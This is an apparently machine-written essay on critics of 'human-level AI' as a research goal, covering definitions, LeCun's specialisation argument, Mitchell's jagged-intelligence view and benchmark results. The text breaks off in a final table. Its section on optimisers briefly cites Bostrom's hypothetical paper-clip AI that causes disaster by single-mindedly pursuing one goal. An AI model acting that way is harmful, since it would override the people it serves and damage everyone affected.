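# Critics of "human-level AI" as a target: Yann LeCun, Melanie Mitchell and Mustafa Suleyman

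## What "human-level AI" means and which humans it refers to

Human-level AI is artificial intelligence that matches people across most or all mental tasks. It is most often called artificial general intelligence, or AGI. Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* traces the term's popularity to computer scientists of the late 1990s and early 2000s who felt that their field had narrowed to single tasks such as chess. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and other leading laboratories now pursue AGI, but it has no agreed definition. People who use the term tend not to say whether they mean the level of average adults, skilled workers or the best experts alive. The group chosen for comparison is the human reference class, and this choice can determine whether a system counts as human-level.

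Three critics think the comparison makes a poor target, for different reasons. Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner and formerly chief AI scientist at Meta, holds that human intelligence is specialised, so matching it would not make a machine's intelligence general. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, doubts that intelligence is a single quantity with a human level. Mustafa Suleyman, who co-founded DeepMind and joined Microsoft in 2024 to lead its consumer AI work, objects that the comparison does not show what a system can do in the world. These objections are independent, so one can accept Suleyman's and still believe, contrary to LeCun, that people have general intelligence.

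### What people use the term for

For the laboratories, AGI is primarily a research goal. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI described its mission as making sure that AGI benefits all of humanity, and said it would try to build AGI itself. Principles published in 2026 by its chief executive, Sam Altman, put less weight on AGI and more on present concerns, according to heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026).

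Forecasters treat AGI as an event with a date. In *Debates on the nature of artificial general intelligence*, Mitchell (2024) cites one prediction of a 50% chance of AGI by 2028. At Davos in early 2026, Google DeepMind head Demis Hassabis told Kantrowitz that AGI was five to ten years away (*Inside Google DeepMind's AI Strategy*).

Companies and governments also refer to AGI in their promises and policies. In its charter, OpenAI pledges to stop competing with a safety-conscious rival that comes close to AGI first, and to help that rival instead. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. A reported agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft set a different threshold, AI systems able to generate at least $100 billion in profits. In *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) call this a stark departure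 from OpenAI's public definition. Mitchell notes that the term also appears in the UK's National AI Strategy and in US government documents. Pei Wang, a computer scientist at Temple University, told Scientific American that nobody could write a regulation to fit all the definitions in circulation.

### Three definitions

The wordings below are among the most quoted. The last comes from Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*.

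| Whose definition | Wording | Tasks | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work" | Most of the work that has economic value | Unnamed; by implication, those who do the work now |
| Hassabis, as quoted by Mitchell | "pretty much any cognitive task that humans can do" | Nearly all mental tasks, paid or unpaid | Unnamed; possibly anyone |
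| Hendrycks and colleagues | "match or exceed the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult" | Ten broad mental abilities | One well-educated adult |

OpenAI's charter does not specify which humans a system must outperform. The natural reading is skilled workers, because a machine that outperforms humans at accountancy has to outperform accountants. The word "most" leaves room for exceptions, and Mitchell takes it to exclude jobs that need physical skill. Fortune (2026) gave OpenAI's definition as *all* economically valuable work, done as well as or better than humans do it. Requiring all work makes the test much harder, though allowing a system to match humans rather than outperform them makes it easier.

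Hassabis's phrase covers both paid and unpaid mental tasks. At Davos he set the standard by the most accomplished people, saying AGI would need every human cognitive capability, including those behind Einstein's general relativity and Mozart's music. He also included the physical skill of elite athletes, which his earlier wording leaves out. Kantrowitz objected that such a system would count as a superintelligence. Hassabis replied that individual humans have done these things with human brains, and that superintelligence should mean abilities no brain has, such as thinking in 14 dimensions. His reply works for each achievement separately, but no one person has managed all of them, so a machine that did would still surpass every human who has ever lived.

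Hendrycks and colleagues rule out that kind of composite. Their definition covers the abilities that well-educated individuals commonly have, scored with tests adapted from human psychology, and excludes motor skills and specialised professional know-how. They call it a definition of "human-level AI, not economy-level AI". *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a framework for judging claims about AGI, rates the definition highly for naming its reference class precisely, but notes that it leaves open whether a system may rely on a person's prompts. A machine could meet this standard and still be a poor accountant, or do an accountant's job well and fail the standard because it couldn't store what it learned last week.

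### A worked example

Suppose a system takes three tests, each marked out of 100. The numbers are invented.

| | Translating a contract | Diagnosing from case notes | Planning delivery routes | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The system | 90 | 70 | 65 | 75 |
| Average adults | 21 | 15 | 48 | 28 |
| Skilled workers in each field | 84 | 78 | 60 | 74 |
| Top experts in each field | 97 | 93 | 86 | 92 |

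The system beats average adults on every test, so a journalist could fairly report that it had passed human level, but it loses to top experts on every test. It beats skilled translators and route planners but trails skilled doctors, so compared with skilled workers it is human-level if the rule is "most tasks" but not if the rule is "all tasks". Averaging the scores would put it one point ahead of these workers and hide the gap in diagnosis, which is the figure a hospital would want.

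The table also obscures whether the system is being compared with one person or several. No one person scores 84, 78 and 60, because those figures come from translators, doctors and planners respectively. A good translator might score 84 on the contract but would probably do no better than an average adult on the other two tests. The system beats that translator on all three tests but loses to the doctor at diagnosis.

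One remedy is to replace the single threshold with several levels. In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind proposed six, running from "No AI" to "Superhuman". A system counts as "emerging AGI" if it equals or slightly beats an unskilled human at a wide range of nonphysical tasks. This definition identifies a group of people for comparison, but as Scientific American points out, the proposal does not specify which tasks to use or how to measure human performance.

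### The case for a human yardstick

The main reason for measuring machines against people is that people are the only known example of broad intelligence. In an interview with Harry Stebbings, transcribed on Versolexis, Hassabis called the brain the only existence proof we have that general intelligence is possible. Hendrycks and colleagues start from the same fact and draw on more than a century of psychologists' work on which mental abilities people have and how to test them. Without the human comparison, there would be no example to check a definition of broad intelligence against. But an existence proof shows only that general intelligence is possible, which is no reason to aim for exactly the human level. Musser (2026), in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, quotes Ben Goertzel, a pioneer of AGI research, who calls the human level "an arbitrary point".

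The comparison is also easy to understand. A score of 70 on a diagnostic test means little to most readers until they learn that doctors average 78.

Forecasts of wages or unemployment also need to compare machines with people. Whether a firm gives a job to a machine depends heavily on how well the machine does it, and at what price, compared with the person who does it now.

These reasons support comparisons with different groups of people. Predictions about jobs need a comparison with the workers in a particular trade, and Hendrycks and colleagues say their measure does not directly predict automation. For a general reader, ordinary adults are probably the most useful comparison. Hassabis's argument from the existence proof leads him to compare machines with everything that human brains have ever achieved. There is a good case for comparing machines with particular groups of people, but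 a weaker one for speaking of a single human level.

### The claims of September 2026

The choice of measure became a public dispute when OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. "For me personally, I do think we're there," the company's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the 'AGI Era' Has Arrived*. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that he left users to decide whether Astra met the definition of AGI. But in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, he said that AGI had turned out to be "almost this blurry thing" and that the previous model, Astra or the next one would cross most people's threshold.

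Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote on X on 6 September, without qualification, that AGI had arrived. Roytburg (2026) noted in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* that Huang did not mention the test he had offered in March, the ability to create a $1 billion company. Huang also had a financial interest in the claim, because Nvidia supplied the chips that trained Astra and had put $30 billion into OpenAI in February, according to The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026). That interest is a reason to ask for evidence, but it does not make the claim false.

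AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) found that neither man had specified a definition, test or threshold, and that no generally accepted test exists. Astra's results were strong. On ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark that requires a system to work out the goals of unfamiliar environments without instructions, it scored 62.7% in the standard set-up and 99.9% in one that preserved its reasoning between requests. It needed fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels. But ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, said it was not claiming AGI. Within days OpenAI published a proof on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. According to OpenAI, an internal model more capable than Astra generated the proof, and Astra then put it into formal, checkable form and verified it. Even this proof would not meet the standard Hassabis set at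 Davos, where he said that coming up with a breakthrough conjecture is much harder than solving one.

Other observers' answers followed from their definitions of AGI, so they could agree on Astra's test scores and still disagree about whether it was AGI. Basil Halperin, an economist at the University of Virginia, told Roytburg that by the standard of a well-educated adult the models had "absolutely not" achieved AGI. His example was a transfer of music playlists that he had to supervise for three hours, but he had used GPT-5.6, an older model, so it is weak evidence about Astra. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, argued to Musser that AGI came with the first large language models, because they could do things nobody had directly trained them to do. He treats generality as separate from level of ability, so even a barely articulate system can be general.

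### Calls to drop the term

Some researchers have concluded that the term AGI now does more harm than good. Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, argued in 2026 that it was useful when every real system was narrow. The differences between definitions hardly mattered then, because all of them were far off in roughly the same direction. Toner compares the concept to a "fuzzy cloud" and thinks today's systems are inside it, past some definitions and well short of others. Their abilities are also jagged, meaning far above people's on some tasks and below them on similar ones, so definitions that once seemed likely to be met together may be met years apart. Toner would rather have people name the milestone they mean, such as fully automated AI research, AI that no longer needs humans to supply its energy and chips, or AI as adaptable as humans. The last of these still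 compares AI with humans, though it avoids the term AGI.

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues object to AGI as a goal as well as a term. They describe six traps that talk of AGI makes worse, including an illusion of consensus, adopting goals because of luck or financial incentive rather than merit, and using generality to put off deciding what a tool is for. They want the field to pursue many specific goals and to let more disciplines and communities help choose them. They accept that careful definitions can help, but argue that a better definition would not solve these problems, because people often embrace AGI out of a desire for one unifying vision for the whole field, which conflicts with having many goals. A definition as exact as that of Hendrycks and colleagues would meet part of Toner's complaint if everyone adopted it, but it would barely address this objection.

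## Yann LeCun: human intelligence is specialised, not general

LeCun told the Google executive James Manyika in *Learning Abstractions* (2026) that he had no doubt machines would one day be as intelligent as humans in every domain. He objects to the word "general". He argues that people use AGI to mean human-level AI, and that the term wrongly implies human intelligence is general, when evolution shaped it for the tasks that helped our species survive. Unlike Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, who want the field to do without a unifying goal, LeCun wants to give it a different one.

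### Two arguments from vision

In a 2019 interview, available as AI Podcast Clips' *Yann LeCun*, LeCun began with the optic nerve, which carries about a million fibres from each eye to the brain. He imagined cutting the fibres and inserting a device that reconnects them in a fixed random order. All the information would still get through, but signals from two neighbouring points would reach distant parts of the visual cortex. Neurons there connect mainly to their neighbours, so they couldn't easily combine the two signals. LeCun said that even someone who had this operation in infancy would never learn to see as well as someone with normal wiring. He calls the cortex specialised because its wiring relies on nearby points in the world being related.

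This is a thought experiment, and it shows only that the brain would learn this task less well. Some related evidence comes from machines. In *The No Free Lunch Theorem*, Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) rearranged tables of data, such as airline delays, as images and trained computer-vision networks on them. Those networks also rely on local connections, and the tables had no spatial layout to exploit. The networks still learned patterns that held for new data, so wiring that suits one kind of problem need not prevent a system from learning others.

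LeCun's other argument compares the number of possible visual tasks with the number a brain could perform. He treats each optic nerve fibre as either on or off, and each task as a yes/no question about the resulting pattern, such as whether it shows a cat. Each task is then a function that assigns yes or no to every possible pattern. Three fibres can form 8 patterns (2 × 2 × 2), and the answer for each can be yes or no, so there are 2^8, or 256, functions.

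Now suppose 4 bits of memory determine everything a device does. Those bits have 16 possible settings, and each setting fixes one function, so the device can compute at most 16 of the 256 possible functions. With more fibres, the number of possible functions soon becomes enormous.

| Fibres | Possible patterns | Possible functions |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 256 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 2^1,024, a number with 309 digits |
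| 1,000,000 | 2^1,000,000 | 2^(2^1,000,000) |

In 2019 LeCun gave the total number of functions as 2^1,000,000, which is the number of patterns. He gave the correct figure in December 2025, when he repeated the argument on X and added an upper limit on the number of functions the brain can represent. He assumed 100 trillion synapses, the connections between neurons, and 32 bits to describe each one. That makes 3.2×10^15 bits, so the limit is 2^(3.2×10^15) functions. That exponent has 16 digits, while the exponent in the total number of functions has 301,030.

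The arithmetic is sound, but it applies to every finite machine. A computer that stored one bit on each of the roughly 10^80 atoms in the observable universe would also miss almost all the functions. The count therefore can't show that people are more specialised than other minds or machines. It is also unclear whether the missing functions matter. Nearly all of them are arbitrary lists of answers with no description much shorter than the list itself, so nobody could set them as tasks.

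LeCun accepts that no machine could be general in this sense, and told Manyika that there can never be a completely general intelligence. But people who call human intelligence general usually mean something weaker, such as the ability to learn many different trades. To persuade them, he needs to point to worthwhile tasks that people do badly.

### The exchange with Hassabis

LeCun's usual example is chess. He said on a podcast in December 2025 that people "suck" at it because they lack the memory to search through enough sequences of moves, according to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*. Hassabis replied on X that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He accepted that any finite system has to specialise to some degree in the problems it learns from, but he called the brain general in the sense of a Turing machine, an idealised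 computer with unlimited memory that can carry out any computation. He argued that such a system could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data, and that brains and today's large AI models are approximately such systems. He also thought it amazing that people, whose brains evolved for hunting and gathering, had invented chess at all.

LeCun answered that a trained person with endless pens and paper could carry out any computation, but would be hopelessly inefficient at most. He also conceded that the disagreement was "largely one of vocabulary".

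LeCun and Hassabis set very different standards for "general". Nothing could meet LeCun's, while a 1980s home computer would meet much of Hassabis's, because it too could run any program if it had unlimited memory. A Turing machine can run any program but may still be poor at working out, from experience, which one a problem needs. Hassabis's better evidence is what people have learned to do, from science to building airliners. LeCun does not dispute those achievements, but he denies that they make human intelligence general.

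### Three conditions for a goal

Two months later LeCun took vocabulary more seriously. With Judah Goldfeder, Philippe Wyder and Ravid Shwartz-Ziv, he argued in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) that semantics are extremely important when a term defines the goal of a whole field. If researchers believe human intelligence is general, they may settle for imitating humans, which the four consider far too limited an aim.

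They argue that Magnus Carlsen, whom many consider the greatest chess player ever, only looks good at chess because humans in general are bad at it. He is much better than other people, but it is now fairly easy to write a program that beats him. The example is a useful warning against judging ability only by comparison with other humans. It is weaker evidence that people are specialised, because generality concerns the range of things someone can learn, not how well they do at one of them. Carlsen could presumably have learned law or plumbing instead, which a chess program could not.

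Goldfeder and colleagues then argue that a research goal must be feasible, be internally consistent and offer a clear way to measure progress. In their view, definitions of AGI that cover every computable task are not feasible, and definitions that cover only what humans do, or only paid work, are inconsistent because they call a limited range of tasks general. Definitions that require a system to perform tasks, rather than learn them, are hard to assess because testers would have to keep adding tasks.

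Their table of failed definitions includes OpenAI's wording twice. In one row they credit it to the Google DeepMind researchers who proposed levels of AGI and call it inconsistent, and in another they credit it to OpenAI and call it not assessable. They explain in a note that each row gives only one fault even when a definition has several, which accounts for the two verdicts but not for the duplicate entry. OpenAI could also escape the charge of inconsistency by renaming its goal "economic AI", without changing the goal itself.

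### What the no free lunch theorem rules out

The claim that true generality is not feasible rests on the no free lunch theorem, according to which no learning or search method beats any other when performance is averaged equally over all possible problems. With three fibres, for example, suppose a learner has seen the right answers for seven of the eight patterns and must guess the eighth. Two of the 256 functions fit those answers, one with yes for the last pattern and one with no. If all functions are equally likely, any guess has a 50% chance of being right, however good the learner is.

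LeCun concludes that any system can learn only a small number of tasks efficiently. Goldfeder and colleagues add that a system with finite energy would have almost none for each task if it had to handle infinitely many. But the theorem depends on giving every problem equal weight, which a measure of general intelligence doesn't have to do.

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter gave problems unequal weights in *Universal Intelligence* (2007), where they defined intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They score an agent π as follows:

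Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

The sum runs over every computable environment μ in which the total reward cannot exceed 1. V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in that environment, and K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so one with a 10-bit description counts 1,024 times as much as one with a 20-bit description.

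Some agents do score higher than others on this measure. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that defeated Garry Kasparov at chess, scores very low because it can do nothing else. Legg and Hutter rank it below a simple program that records which actions have brought rewards and usually repeats the best one. An agent can score higher without mastering every environment, which would be impossible. The measure's main drawback is that K can only be approximated.

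Legg and Hutter justify the preference for simple environments by Occam's razor, the principle of choosing the simplest hypothesis that fits the data, but *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects that argument. LeCun thinks simplicity depends on the observer. In 2019 he suggested that the motion of gas molecules, which we know only as heat, might have a strong structure that people cannot perceive. K is less subjective than this suggests, because switching to another programming language changes it by at most a fixed amount, the length of a program that translates between the two languages. That amount can still matter when the descriptions are short.

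Goldblum and colleagues tested whether real problems look like random draws from all possible ones. Random labels can almost never be compressed, but they compressed the labels in two standard image collections and most of the tables they tried. Real data therefore doesn't fit the assumption that all functions are equally likely. They also found that the language model GPT-3 assigned higher probability to simple number sequences, and that this bias was stronger in larger versions. They argue that the structure shared by real datasets allows a single learner to do well on many kinds of problem.

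Specialists may therefore do better still. Goldfeder and colleagues cite AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures accurately because it was designed and trained for that one task. They doubt that a system built to fold both proteins and laundry would match it, but they acknowledge that learning several tasks together can help when the tasks have something in common. Goldblum and colleagues point out that general-purpose networks have replaced many older programs designed for single tasks. The theorem therefore can't be used to predict whether a specialist will do better, which has to be determined for each task.

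### Superhuman adaptable intelligence

Goldfeder and colleagues propose superhuman adaptable intelligence, or SAI, as the goal. Such a system could adapt "to exceed humans at any task humans can do", and could also learn useful tasks that are beyond people. They measure progress by how quickly a system learns new tasks. By this measure, a system that can do ten jobs and learns a new one in a day is ahead of one that can do 100 but needs months of retraining for each new one.

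Measuring how fast a system learns avoids an endless list of skills to test, but someone still has to choose the tasks. One system might learn languages faster than another and laboratory techniques more slowly, and the definition has no rule for ranking them. Goldfeder and colleagues count tasks beyond human ability only if they have "utility", but leave other researchers to define it. Learning time is also ambiguous, because a developer can shorten it by using more computers, even if the system needs just as many examples. SAI therefore only partly meets their own third condition, that it be assessable. A commentator in Machine Learning Times liked the word "adaptable" because it refers to something measurable, but thought that "superhuman" and "intelligence" kept the hype that helps start-ups raise money.

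### Advanced machine intelligence and world models

LeCun has another name for what he wants to build, advanced machine intelligence or AMI. It refers to the kind of intelligence found in animals and humans, not necessarily at a human level. SAI sets a goal in terms of learning speed, while AMI describes what a system should be able to do and how. In a talk in Paris in February 2025, which Language Log's *AMI not AGI?* quotes, LeCun said such systems need to:

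- learn world models from sensory input such as video;
- have a memory that persists;
- plan actions to achieve an objective, and reason;
- be controllable and safe by design, not through later fine-tuning.

The main component is the world model, which predicts the state that would follow from the present state of the world and a possible action. The system can then search for a series of actions that should produce a given result, including in situations it has never encountered. LeCun thinks the predictions should leave out most of the detail. He told Manyika that physicists can predict the pressure of a gas from its temperature and volume without tracking individual molecules, and that a system trying to predict every pixel of a video would fail.

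There is some evidence that this works. Meta trained V-JEPA 2, a model of this type, on more than a million hours of internet video, according to a summary reproduced on Language Log. After further training on less than 62 hours of robot recordings, the model could plan how robot arms in two laboratories should pick up and place objects, with no data from those laboratories. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that LeCun left Meta to pursue the approach at a company also called AMI, which raised a reported $1 billion.

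LeCun thinks large language models will not reach human-level intelligence. He told Manyika that developers have to train the models for every situation they may encounter, and that the models give nonsensical answers to questions outside that training.

### GPT-6 Astra and the speed of learning

ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar games, tests something close to this. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7% with a minimal interface, which is the same for every company's model and carries forward only the notes the model chooses to keep. That run cost $26,098. Astra scored 99.9% with the Provider Adapter, which uses OpenAI's own methods to keep the model's hidden reasoning and condense long conversations. That run cost less, $18,817, and Astra still reached 96.7% with the adapter when its reasoning effort was set to "none".

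Many reports compare the 99.9% with the 7.8% scored by OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, points out that Sol's score came from the standard set-up. The fair comparison is between 62.7% and 7.8%, which is still an eightfold rise.

The comparison with people on learning speed comes from the Provider Adapter, where Astra took 51.7% fewer actions per level on average than the human baseline. ARC Prize set that baseline by testing about 500 members of the public, not selected for skill at puzzles, and taking the median for those who completed each level. Counting actions measures how much experience a player needs, even when the player has extra computing power.

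Astra also wrote compact notes on how each game worked, which ARC Prize calls symbolic world models, and used them to plan its moves. The result counts against LeCun's claim that developers must train such models for every situation, since Astra worked out new games for itself. It is weaker evidence about the physical world, because the games follow fixed rules and have definite goals, while LeCun wants systems that learn from sensory data such as video. Gary Marcus, a longstanding critic of language models, welcomed the symbolic world models but wrote that the key question was how robust the ability is (*Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, 2026).

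### People as the yardstick again

ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Goldfeder and colleagues accept human performance as a reference point early in development, but warn that relying on it too heavily could aim research at the wrong target. Yet their own definition requires a system to "exceed humans" without specifying which humans. It is unclear whether a system that learned to play chess better than most adults but worse than Carlsen would qualify.

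LeCun makes such comparisons often. In a May 2025 interview that Language Log quotes, he said that scaling up language models would not lead to "human-level AI". According to Dina, he told an audience in Paris in July 2026 that a child learns more about the world by watching it than the biggest chatbot learns from all the text online. In posts that same month, when he was also arguing with Andrew Gordon Wilson, one of Goldblum's co-authors, he compared machines with teenagers, ten-year-olds and cats. He has also predicted that machines will surpass people in every domain where people are intelligent. A commenter on the LessWrong forum post *yann lecun on agi and ai safety* observed that such machines would meet most people's definition of AGI.

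None of this contradicts his objection to the word "general", which he told Manyika was the only thing he disagreed with. But it is hard to reconcile with the stronger claim, in the paper he co-wrote, that human baselines have little to do with the route to superhuman ability. His own comparisons are useful because they are specific. A ten-year-old or a cat can learn things about the physical world that he thinks language models cannot.

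## Melanie Mitchell: intelligence is not a single quantity

In a short essay for the journal *Science* on 21 March 2024, Mitchell argued that intelligence isn't a single quantity. If she is right, there may be no single human level for a machine to reach. Her objection would stand even if LeCun were wrong and human intelligence were fully general.

### A shrinking goal

The founders of AI wanted machines with general intelligence like people's, and they expected them soon. In 1965 Herbert Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Marvin Minsky as saying that within three to eight years a machine would be able to "read Shakespeare, grease a car, play office politics, tell a joke" and have a fight.

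For decades afterwards, only narrow systems succeeded. According to Mitchell, researchers learned that it is much easier to build a machine that wins at chess than one that folds laundry or fixes plumbing. The definition of AGI therefore shrank to cover only "cognitive tasks".

Mitchell reports that many people who study biological intelligence doubt that its cognitive part can be separated from the rest and captured in a machine without a body. Psychologists have found that important aspects of human intelligence depend on physical and emotional experience. An individual's intelligence also relies heavily on other people and on culture.

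### Optimisers and organisms

AI researchers often picture intelligence as a single agent maximising a reward. DeepMind's AlphaGo, for example, learned to win at the board game Go, and GPT-4 learned to predict the next word. If intelligence is the ability to optimise, it makes sense to ask how much of it a system has, and to imagine increasing it until a machine is thousands of times cleverer than a person. It also makes sense to fear a machine that causes a disaster by pursuing one goal, as in Nick Bostrom's story of an AI that turns everything on Earth into paper clips.

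According to Mitchell, most cognitive scientists would reject the idea that intelligence is a single quantity that can be increased at will. They would describe it as a complex mix of general and specialised abilities, mostly adapted to a particular evolutionary niche. She cites no survey to show that most hold this view. She doesn't go as far as LeCun, since the mix she describes includes general abilities.

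Bowen Xu, a doctoral student at Temple University, published a reply two days later. Xu argued that "general" in AGI means "not tied to one domain". Many AGI researchers had long held that such a system should have several goals, learned from experience and sometimes in conflict, so the paper-clip story does not describe what they want to build. Xu accepted that abilities depend on a body, but argued that a system's way of learning could still be general. Xu's reply is a good answer on fixed goals but a weaker defense of a single scale of intelligence, because a learner that isn't tied to one domain could still learn some things much better than others.

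Mitchell also doubts that a machine could multiply its own intelligence by rewriting its software, since people cannot easily re-engineer their brains. That comparison looks weaker now that AI writes most of Google DeepMind's production code. In November 2026, one of the company's leaders called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains. But a month earlier, the company reported no significant speed-up in its overall progress, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes.

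### Where the essay stops

Mitchell's last argument is that the history of AI gives little reason to trust intuitions about AGI. Scholars once predicted that a machine would need general human-level intelligence to beat people at chess, translate between languages or hold a conversation. Machines went on to do all three, and Mitchell says that the predictions were wrong and that human-level intelligence turned out to be more complex than researchers had expected. Her argument applies to sceptics too, because people who cannot tell what a task requires also cannot reliably say what machines will never do.

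Mitchell writes that the meaning and coherence of AGI are still under debate, and that only long-term scientific work on the general principles of intelligence will settle the matter. That work might resemble astrobiology, which makes predictions about forms of life that nobody has seen. She does not conclude that AGI is impossible or meaningless and, unlike LeCun, she proposes no replacement goal.

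Mitchell's view of intelligence is tentative. *Foundations of Intelligence in Natural and Artificial Systems* (2021), a workshop report, records her suggestion that intelligence involves a model of oneself and one's environment that can run simulations and generate expectations. This resembles LeCun's world model. At the same workshop, she called it a fallacy to describe intelligence "purely", without considering the limits, biases and goals of a particular kind of agent.

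### Jagged intelligence

In June 2026 Mitchell published a longer essay on AI's uneven abilities, *Jagged Intelligence*, in The Yale Review. One of her examples is a word problem in which Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's are smaller than average. The answer is 190, because the kiwis' size doesn't matter. Researchers at Apple found that irrelevant remarks like this one made every model they tested do substantially worse. They published that result in 2025, so it is weak evidence about the models of late 2026.

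Mitchell also thinks benchmarks exaggerate what AI can do. GPT-4 did very well on programming problems published before its training ended in 2021 and much worse on later ones, which suggests that the earlier problems were in its training data. Another network learned to classify skin lesions accurately, partly by detecting rulers, which appeared more often in photographs of malignant lesions.

Mitchell's most important point for human-level AI is that tests designed for people, such as IQ tests and the bar exam, rely on the candidate not having memorised thousands of books or large parts of the internet. A good score may therefore predict success for a person but not for a machine, and a person and a machine with the same score may have very different abilities.

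In Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), Mitchell describes AI as "alien intelligence" and offers six principles for assessing it better. She wants to adapt the methods psychologists use with babies and animals, who cannot explain their answers. One cautionary case is a horse in the early 1900s that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to unintended cues from people.

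*Jagged Intelligence* also raises the possibility that AI systems shouldn't be compared with people at all. Some scholars class language models with writing, libraries and markets, which give people access to knowledge that others have accumulated. It would be odd to ask whether a library had reached human level. Simon and Allen Newell wanted to call the field "complex information processing", and Mitchell thinks the name "artificial intelligence" encouraged people to see AI as an individual mind. The comparison with libraries fits chatbots that answer questions more closely than it fits agents that work alone for hours.

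### Right answers from the wrong rules

Mitchell's research group has used a collection of puzzles called ConceptARC to test whether AI models solve them using the same ideas as people. Each puzzle shows a few coloured grids before and after a change, and the solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The rules use simple concepts such as "inside and outside". In *Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks* (2023), the group found that GPT-4 solved far fewer of the puzzles than people did.

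Two years later, the gap in scores had closed for puzzles given as numbers. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025), which Mitchell co-authored, reports tests of three reasoning models on 480 puzzles. The models received the grids either as images or as tables of numbers, with each number standing for a colour. OpenAI's o3 got 77.1% right from the number tables, while people, who saw images, got 73%. Given images, o3 got only 5.6% right, or 29.2% when it could also write and run Python code.

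The models and the people also had to state the rule in words, and the researchers judged whether it captured the intended idea. In one puzzle, the answer was the colour in the middle. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 instead found the values that appeared least often and chose the second smallest. Its rule gave the right answer but relied on the arbitrary numbers that stood for the colours.

About 27% of o3's correct answers came with an unintended or incorrect rule, compared with about 7% of people's. The gap may be smaller, because the researchers couldn't classify the rules behind another 19% or so of people's correct answers. The human figure could be as high as 26%, but only if every one of those rules was a shortcut. Nobody has tested whether people would also take shortcuts if they saw tables of numbers.

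When given images and Python, o3 stated the intended rule for 40% of the puzzles but produced the right grid for only 29.2%. Beger and colleagues conclude that accuracy alone can overestimate a model's grasp of abstract ideas when the model works from text and underestimate it when the model works from images.

Two members of that team contributed to a larger study, *ConceptARC at Scale* (Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues, 2026), which used 1,600 new puzzles with ten test grids each. The best model, Qwen3.5-27B, got 63% of the grids right. It solved at least one grid in 93% of the puzzles but all ten in only 23%. If it had been equally likely to solve every grid, it would have solved all ten in about 1% of the puzzles, so it evidently handled some rules much better than others.

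Mondorf and colleagues also examined the model's internal representations. Puzzles that needed the same operation, such as recolouring or moving an object, tended to have similar representations even when their rules and layouts differed. This suggests the model forms some abstractions of its own, but the researchers have not shown that it uses them to reach its answers. They tested no proprietary models, so the results provide little evidence about GPT-6 Astra.

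### Do abilities form one scale?

Charles Spearman observed in 1904 that people who do well on one mental test usually do well on others. According to *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026), a single statistical factor, known as *g*, typically accounts for 40–60% of the variation in people's scores. This is good evidence that human mental abilities are related.

But *g* may summarise the pattern without causing it. Scores would also correlate if the tests drew on overlapping sets of separate abilities, or if those abilities helped one another develop. And *g* is based on differences between people, so it doesn't measure how far people in general are from a machine.

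AI models show a similar pattern. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, compared how 15 benchmarks rank models. The median correlation between two benchmarks was 0.73, where 1 would mean identical rankings. It was 0.79 for benchmarks of the same kind, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 for benchmarks of different kinds. Mitchell writes in *Jagged Intelligence* that skill at one task often predicts skill at similar tasks in people but not in AI. That claim is too strong for whole benchmarks, though it holds up better for small changes to a single question.

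Part of the correlation comes from comparing old models with new ones, since a model from 2025 beats one from 2019 at almost everything. When Krakauer looked at shorter periods, one factor explained 92% of the variation among eight models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but only 64% among four released after September 2024. Four models are far too few to establish that AI abilities are becoming less correlated.

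Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* gives two possible reasons for the correlation. Models may have one underlying ability that improves everything at once, or developers may be working on many unrelated abilities at the same time because customers want them all. Epoch found a main factor that explained about half the variation, and a weaker one on which Anthropic's Claude models scored highest. Models that scored high on the weaker factor were good at computer tasks and relatively poor at vision and advanced mathematics. Epoch treats this as slight evidence that developers have to develop each ability separately.

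Even a perfect correlation would not fix a human level. Suppose three models and an average adult take two tests, with these invented scores:

| | Science questions | Visual puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 40 | 20 |
| Model B | 60 | 40 |
| Model C | 80 | 60 |
| Average adult | 30 | 95 |

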